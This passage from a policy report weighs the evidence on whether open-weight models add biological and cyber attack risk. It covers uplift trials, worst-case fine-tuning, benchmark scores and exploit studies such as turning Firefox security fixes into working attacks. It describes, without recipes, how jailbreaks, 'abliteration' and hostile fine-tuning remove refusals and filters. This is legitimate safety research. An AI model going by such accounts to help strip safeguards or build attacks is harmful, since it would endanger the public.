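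The novices completed 39 phases with Llama and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. They were also about nine minutes faster on the phases they reached both times, but none of them took full control of a machine. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with Llama. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). If Llama had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time.

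Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was smaller than they wanted and that the study could detect only large effects, so Llama could still have given novices a moderate benefit. Everyone used Llama in the second hour, after an hour of practice, which could have exaggerated its benefit, though time pressure late in the session could have hidden some of it. Both machines were among the easiest on the training site, and Llama might help more, or less, on a harder target.

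Wan and colleagues also compared Llama with other models. In simulated spear-phishing conversations, with language models playing the victims, human graders rated GPT-4 Turbo's persuasiveness at an average of 2.90 out of 5 and Llama's at 2.62. On very small programs with deliberate flaws, Llama scored over 20% higher than GPT-4 Turbo. When Llama had to attack a Windows machine on its own, it found open ports but never successfully exploited a flaw. They concluded that Llama's risks were comparable to those of other leading models, open and closed.

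*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a separate experiment on chemical and biological attacks. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had a Llama 3 model with web search, calculation tools and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Experts scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success.

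Teams with Llama did not score significantly higher than teams without it. This was true for chemical and biological scenarios separately, and for both the 405B and 70B models. Meta judged the risk from release to be low.

Before the main study, Meta calculated how many participants it would need to detect an effect of a given size (a power analysis) and considered its sample sufficient. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives neither the number of participants nor the smallest effect the study could have detected, so readers cannot tell whether the result rules out a modest uplift or only a large one.

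Both experiments used the internet as their baseline and had no group working with a closed model, so they could show how much Llama helped compared with older technology, but not compared with GPT-4. Wan and colleagues also noted that attackers who fine-tuned Llama might get further with autonomous hacking than the researchers had in their tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A year later, OpenAI tested what such an attacker could achieve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that developers usually test the version they release, whereas a determined attacker would retrain it. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b separately to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and kept the resulting models private. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a seven-figure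 dollar computing budget who could not build a model of this quality from scratch, because an adversary who could would gain less from the release.

The study compared the tuned models with OpenAI's own limits and with models that were already available. OpenAI's internal rules define "High" biological capability as the ability to give a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. The main closed comparison model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that level. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

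In biology, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. Its results against the open models varied:

- It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge.
- It was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory protocols.
- It was within the margin of error of all three on long questions about biological threats.
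- It was clearly ahead of them on a new set of laboratory problems that experts had written for the study. Even there, it scored below 36.4%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran its own tests and found that the tuned model scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing and similar to o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier.

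OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this underestimated the rivals' worst case. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was, which supports the conclusion that its marginal risk was small. It also means the open models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores in the study suggest.

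OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during the study, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The new models were competitive with the tuned gpt-oss, which strengthened the case for release even though gpt-oss had not become safer. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small advances could add up to a dangerous level.

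Fine-tuning made little difference on cybersecurity tests. On professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, the tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

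Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live system. The cyber tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they do not show whether it added any capability beyond that of rival open models.

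OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. It declined an urgent recommendation to use stronger supporting software in all the tests, because it expected little further gain.

The study did not test people using gpt-oss, and most of its biology tests were harmless substitutes for the tasks an attacker would face. It therefore measured the model's capability, from which uplift has to be inferred. Meta measured uplift directly, but with a model that had not been trained for the attack.

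### What others found about DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), DeepSeek's peer-reviewed account of R1, appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. The company had released the weights almost eight months earlier, so the paper came too late for outsiders to use it to judge whether the release was wise.

In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that security shortcomings and censorship could endanger application developers, consumers and US national security. Much of this concerns risks to people who rely on the models. A company can suffer from a model's security flaws even if the model gives criminals no new abilities, so the main findings do not show how much marginal risk DeepSeek added.

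OpenAI's study provides more direct evidence. Its researchers used jailbreaks to bypass refusals in R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and reported that all three appeared able to combine information on every stage of creating a biological threat. R1-0528 is DeepSeek's improved version of R1 from May 2025, so this result does not describe the model released that January.

Meta had tested an earlier Qwen model, Qwen 2 72B, in the phishing simulation by Wan and colleagues. A language model acting as judge rated it significantly more successful than Llama 3.1 405B.

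These tests show some of what the models can do, but not what DeepSeek and Alibaba examined before release. They provide part of the evidence for the framework's fourth step, on marginal risk, but can't be used to score either company on all six steps.

### Reflection AI's test against other open models

By 2026, at least one developer was using the term "marginal risk" in its release decision. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models. The company rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. This rating means that, compared with similar open models, Beam does not materially expand the threat or shift the balance between attack and defence.

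Beam scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models. Four others scored within one point of it, and every model beat the human expert reference of 31%. Reflection AI concluded that Beam's biological capabilities fell within the existing range. That is a sound answer to a question about marginal risk but, as NTIA had warned, it is not by itself a reason to release a model.

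Reflection AI also ran a trial with twenty people who had no scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other source of information. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

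The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial is weak evidence for this because it had no group using only the internet. It also had only ten people per group, too few to show how often a novice would do as well as the one high scorer. That frequency may matter more than the average when the harm is rare and catastrophic.

### How many of the six steps did developers complete?

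The table shows how the main study or report from each of the three developers scores on the six steps. "Incomplete" means what it does in the 2024 paper. Some of the scores are debatable.

| Step | Meta: Wan and colleagues | OpenAI: Wallace and colleagues | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Complete: novice and expert hackers | Complete: skilled attacker with a large budget | Complete: novice seeking a biological weapon |
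| 2. Assess existing risk | Incomplete: skill with a search engine, but not the damage attacks already do | Incomplete: existing models, but not existing attacks | Incomplete: mentions that similar models are available |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete: mentions practical barriers without measuring them |
| 4. Find evidence of marginal risk | Complete: against the internet | Complete for biology; in cyber, against o3 only | Complete: against other open models |
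| 5. Assess how easy new defences would be | Incomplete: offers a filter that attackers can leave out | Incomplete: calls for investment in resilience | Incomplete: mentions benefits to defenders |
| 6. State uncertainties | Complete | Complete | Complete |

All three developers completed steps one, four and six. The incomplete steps mostly concern conditions outside the model, such as how many attacks already happen and how well hospitals, laboratories and software companies could withstand more. AI developers have no special knowledge of these conditions, but Kapoor and colleagues relied heavily on them when they judged the marginal risk in automated vulnerability detection to be low. Tests that show whether a model is more capable than its rivals may therefore not show whether that judgment still holds.

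The developers also chose different baselines for the fourth step, so "no significant marginal risk" means something different in each case. Meta's participants might have done just as well with GPT-4, and Reflection AI's might have done better with a search engine.

### Why refusal rates say little about open models

Many developers report how often a model refuses harmful requests. This is useful for a closed model, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

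In OpenAI's study, the released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it refused almost no unsafe requests and beat the human expert baseline of about 20% on the same test. Removing the refusals did not noticeably harm its general abilities. Some of the improvement came from additional training in biology, but the original score of zero did not measure what the model could do without the refusals.

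In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 83% of harmful requests about biological weapons, Qwen 3.8 Max 61% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 24%. These differences matter if people use the models as supplied, for example through an app, but they do not show which model would be most dangerous after an attacker had retrained it. If the pre-release version of Beam refused as often as the final one, refusals may also partly explain its low scores in the trial with novices.

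Separate filters have a similar limitation. Meta released Llama Guard 3, a small model that checks requests and answers for harmful content, and found that it reduced violations of its safety rules by 65% on average. A company hosting Llama can install the filter, but someone running Llama at home can leave it out. Refusals and filters still stop casual misuse and protect the customers of companies that keep them.

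### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove. One approach is unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant versions of unlearning withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights.

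Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their co-authors included Stella Biderman, who had also helped write the 2024 framework. They removed text related to biological hazards before training. Restoring the missing abilities through fine-tuning took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens of text, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The Singapore Consensus describes this as more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training.

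The protein study applied the idea to models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The study describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far, but calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

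In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result. It argued that a model trained on unfiltered data can be made to show the same resistance to tampering, so filtering may contribute little or nothing to that resistance. If that is right, developers cannot assume that a filtered model will be hard to retrain.

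Even if the original result holds, filtering only delays an attacker. The 305 million tokens needed to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* are about 1/78,000 of the 23.8 trillion used in Beam's initial training, and the adversary in OpenAI's study could probably afford that much fine-tuning. Collecting suitable data might be harder, since Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Users can also give a filtered model the missing information by connecting it to the internet, and OpenAI has found that web browsing substantially improves performance on tests of biological risk.

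Less thorough filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved some other biology data. The model still performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a body of text leaves much of the knowledge in place.

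Filtering is also likely to work less well for cyber than for biology. A developer can leave out malware and hacking manuals, as Reflection AI did for Beam, but hacking also depends on programming, planning and using ordinary software tools, which are abilities developers want their models to have.

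## Have open-weight models made biological attacks easier?

Open-weight models now score above human experts on written tests of laboratory virology, so they have probably made the knowledge needed for a biological attack easier to obtain. Whether they help an unskilled person do the laboratory work is much less clear. In a trial with 153 novices, those who used closed models from 2025 were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those who had only the internet. Most of the evidence on how much AI helps comes from closed models, so applying it to open ones requires further assumptions.

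### The null results of early 2024

The two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited against biological uplift came from RAND and OpenAI.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams play attackers and plan a biological attack. Judges scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, plans made with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made with the internet alone (p = 0.64). The study used two models, identified only as A and B, so readers cannot tell whether its result applies to open or closed models. Teams with Model A did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with Model B did slightly worse. A team that concentrated on jailbreaking scored highest, but one team's result could easily be chance.

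OpenAI tested GPT-4, a closed model, with biology experts and students. The company reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) that GPT-4 improved the accuracy of their answers mildly at most, and that the improvement was too small to be conclusive.

A null result means that the researchers could not distinguish any effect from chance, not that the effect was zero. A small study can miss a large effect. Mouton and colleagues warned that their method was sensitive to individual differences between teams, and they wanted future tests to include more models and more researchers. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, singled out the sensitivity to team differences as a limitation.

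The two studies could therefore support the claim that nobody had demonstrated uplift, but they could not rule it out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published in December 2024, still found no meaningful increase in risk from the information in public models. It added that attackers need more than information.

### RAND's later publication

Sceptics often argue that would-be attackers lack tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. At the end of 2025, RAND published a challenge to this argument, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by different researchers from those who ran the 2024 study. Brent and McKelvey (2025) pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argued that language models can put into words much of what such a project requires.

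They then questioned three models from 2024: the open Llama 3.1 405B and the closed ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a dangerous virus, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

That conclusion is stronger than the dialogues can support. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, while a novice might do neither. Making explosives also differs from growing a virus. Meta had tested the same Llama model with teams and found no significant improvement in their plans. Both results can be right, because a model can contain correct instructions that its users fail to find or apply.

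If open and closed models could both give this guidance in 2024, as Brent and McKelvey report, an attacker gained little extra knowledge by choosing an open one. The marginal risk of open models would have come from the lack of monitoring.

### What novices could do at a computer

Researchers ran two trials with novices in 2025 and published the results in February 2026. One of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had non-technical backgrounds and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They were split into a group with language models and a group without, and typically did one longer task each. All the models named in the paper, including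 OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were closed.

Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were an estimated 4.16 times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with the models, while experts scored 31%.

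Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, Long-Form Virology, they scored 53% and the control group 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which may have removed much of the benefit of using a model. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable.

These results are strong evidence that by mid-2025 closed models helped novices more than the internet alone did, at least with questions and tasks on a computer. In July 2024, NTIA had found no such uplift from any model, open or closed. But a novice can raise a test score by passing on the model's answer. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices added little and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

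### What novices could do in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the skills needed to make a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

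The participants used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' separate safety classifiers switched off. Their access was therefore close to what a user of an equally capable open model would have.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

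Hong and colleagues planned their study expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, far more than did. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The study is larger and more realistic than those of 2024, but its main result is still weak evidence against a moderate uplift.

Other measures point to a modest benefit:

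- In cell culture, 69% of the model group and 55% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025).
- The model group reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

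The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. But the pooled analysis does suggest that very large effects, such as a tenfold increase, are unlikely for these models and participants.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Both trials used models of the same generation, so their results must differ mainly because of the tasks and the participants. Hong and colleagues found that in one of the core tasks the models often gave wrong technical details, which an expert might have noticed but novices had little basis for checking. People who used the models more did not do better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

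Better test scores therefore do not translate directly into more laboratory success. However, the gap could narrow as models make fewer errors and people learn to use them. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for advice. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because an attacker might connect a model to specialised software. A later RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), found that AI agents could take the first steps in operating such software, which might reduce the expertise a user needs.

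### Applying the results to open models

The argument for a growing risk from open models is that they match the abilities of closed models some months later, but their safeguards can be removed. If a closed model gives novices uplift, anyone able to run the later open model has the same uplift, and nobody can withdraw it. An attack becomes easier in practice only if the user also has the remaining skills, materials and equipment.

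Open models have very likely caught up with the closed models used in the 2025 trials. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 in biology. The table compares scores from those trials with results that Reflection AI published in November 2026 from tests of 13 open models. It also includes o3's score, reported in *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems.

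| Test | Human experts | Novices with closed models, 2025 | Closed models alone, 2025 | Best open model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 28% | 44% (o3) | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 41% | 41% (average) | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 25% | 49% (best) | 59% (Kimi K3) |

The scores are not exactly comparable. For example, o3's score comes from a version of the virology test that included images, while Reflection AI used 107 text-only questions from a later release. But the open models' lead is large, and even the weakest of the 13 scored 48% on the pathogen test, above the 2025 average for closed models.

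Open models also did well on ABC-Bench Fragment Design, an automated design task, where three of them passed every attempt that Reflection AI scored. In 2025, novices with closed models averaged 78% on the task, against 17% for novices without them. The test has only ten items, and a design that passes a computer check may still fail in a laboratory.

This comparison shows that open models have the knowledge, but it does not show that novices would get the same benefit from them. Neither 2025 trial had a group using a named open model. Reflection AI's trial with novices used open models, but it had no internet-only group, and nearly all the participants scored zero.

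### How much difference do safeguards make?

CAISI tested the biological safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open model, by putting sensitive biological questions to it, other Chinese open models and closed American models. GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share than the other Chinese models but a much larger share than the American ones, and in more detail. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

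CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. The comparison therefore reflects what a user of each model would experience, but it cannot separate a model's trained refusals from a company's filters. CAISI also measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was correct, so the result does not measure uplift.

As CAISI noted, an attacker could remove an open model's refusals, for instance by "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes people doing this to Kimi K2. It also reports a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. But removing refusals can also make a model less capable.

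The benefit of a closed model's safeguards is harder to establish. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards at the time barely hindered this kind of use. But the participants were answering test questions on a research platform, and did not have to hide harmful intent from a company that might investigate them.

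If closed models answered such questions freely in 2025, an equally capable open model posed little marginal risk relative to them, even though both gave uplift over the internet. Stronger safeguards on closed models would increase the marginal risk of open ones even if the open models didn't change. There are signs that this has happened. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, partly because small internal trials had found notable uplift. OpenAI rated the biological capability of its closed ChatGPT Agent "High", according to NTI's *Risky Business*. By July 2026, CAISI had found a clear difference between the American models and GLM-5.2.

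Refusals are also only part of the protection. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI describes using automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse. The company may suspend accounts and, in the worst cases, notify the police. Someone who runs a model privately avoids this monitoring.

### Skills and materials

The physical obstacles are the same whether an attacker uses an open or a closed model, but they affect the total risk because knowledge alone cannot cause an attack. MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, expected shortages of practical skill, materials and equipment to hold back most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports the point about skill, since about 95% of participants failed to complete the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory. The trial did not require them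 to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, all of which a real attacker would have to do, probably in secret.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, gives reasons to doubt that these obstacles will last. Laboratory automation and companies that do experiments for customers could reduce the need for personal skill and equipment, and some kinds of knowledge could help an attacker get round controls on materials. Neither trial tested these possibilities, but they mean that a government relying on physical obstacles has to keep checking whether those obstacles still work.

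A person with some training may be a more realistic threat than a complete novice. They would already have some of the skills that the laboratory participants lacked, and would spot a model's mistakes more easily. Results from novices could therefore understate how much a model helps the people most capable of an attack, or overstate it if those people already know what the model would tell them.

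### Has anyone used an open model in an attack?

The public evidence reviewed here is too limited to establish whether anyone has used an open-weight model in a serious attempt at a biological attack. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The total combines different kinds of attack and different tools, so it does not show how many cases, if any, involved biology or open-weight models.

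Court cases also appear months or years after the conduct they describe. Investigators may struggle to trace help from a model run on a private computer, because no company holds a record of the conversation. Governments may know more than they publish. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that officials keep key evidence about malicious actors and biological weapons confidential.

Serious biological attacks are so rare that even a complete record showing none would be weak evidence about whether open models have raised the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that open models raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 3% a year. The chance of two years without one would fall only from about 98% to 94%.

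## Have open-weight models made cyberattacks easier?

Open-weight models have very probably made some cyberattacks cheaper and easier, but there are no public figures on how many real attacks depended on them. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for software flaws with an open model, and they judged the marginal risk low. In October 2026, researchers reported using an open model to turn published security fixes into working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A month later, a British government agency named cheap open models as one reason attacks had become faster and less expensive.

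The 2024 judgement was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed only the search for flaws. An attacker who has found a flaw still has to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it) and often has to move between computers on a network. Most of the tests from 2026 measured these later stages, so they provide more evidence about what an attacker could achieve than about finding flaws.

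### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, and reported the results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage of building an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24%.

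The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 did not reach it for any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it for 20 on average. Kimi's 32% therefore came from earlier stages, such as making the software crash, which do not by themselves give an attacker control.

The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best closed models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

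UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to attack. Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulated one used in the test. The simulation had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route through it.

Kimi's safeguards did not block any of this work. For the American closed models, the testers switched off the public versions' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, not how much help a criminal could get from each one. An attacker with an ordinary account might get much less help from a closed model than the testers did, but the institutes did not measure how much less.

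The open-weight models also cost less to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and DeepSeek did not get as far into the network as the Claude models. But an attacker looking for any weak target, rather than a particular one, may prefer many cheap attempts to a few good ones.

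### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox updates

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released a month after Kimi K3, had much stronger results. Z.ai had trained it to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models on ExploitBench. CyberGym is closer than ExploitBench to the task Kapoor and colleagues judged, so by Z.ai's figures an open model had overtaken leading public closed models at that task.

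Outside testers also found a large improvement in GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured the model's ability to develop exploit code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

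The most informative study used real software. Developers of open-source programs often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still running. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

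It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Opening the attacker's web page would have exposed files on a user's computer, and potentially their saved passwords. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. They described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

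The $1,000 figure is the computing cost of each successful attack once everything was in place. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting alone from nothing would have to pay for at least some of that preparation, although criminals could also share it.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla's fix on 27 October should make similar attacks harder. Attempts on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 more of computing. Ament and colleagues did not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attempts with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

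Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested models on flaws that were already public. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and gained full control of Windows in eight of 21 cases where the source code was unavailable. With their safeguards switched off, Anthropic's public models also built some exploits, but fewer.

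GLM-5.3 clearly makes cyberattacks easier than older technology did, because exploiting the patch gap used to take considerable time and expertise. It is also more accessible than closed models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations and put safeguards on its public models, while anyone could download GLM-5.3. How much this access helps attackers depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work, and Epoch AI did not repeat the experiment with an ordinary account on a closed service.

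In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious users could do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and Claude's resistance to simple techniques does not show how it would fare against a skilled and patient attacker.

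One of the arguments from 2024 has also weakened. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that looking for flaws in code is not necessarily misuse, so the provider of a closed model would struggle to identify attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since partly addressed this by checking the customer instead of the request. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. If registration works, closed models are a safer baseline than they were in 2024, so the same open model carries more marginal risk.

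### Did defenders keep better access?

Some defenders had a head start of between four and five months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and no comparable open model existed until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The head start was somewhat shorter than the six-to-seven-month lag that Barry found in open models' cyber ability in general.

Participants in Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

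Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both the model and the developers' improved techniques for directing models and filtering out false reports. The improvement began before Mythos. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, more than all sources combined had reported in any single month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity.

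The arrangement has continued with newer models. In November, OpenAI gave Mozilla details of 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber, along with suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model also wrote 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which shows why OpenAI might want to control who uses it.

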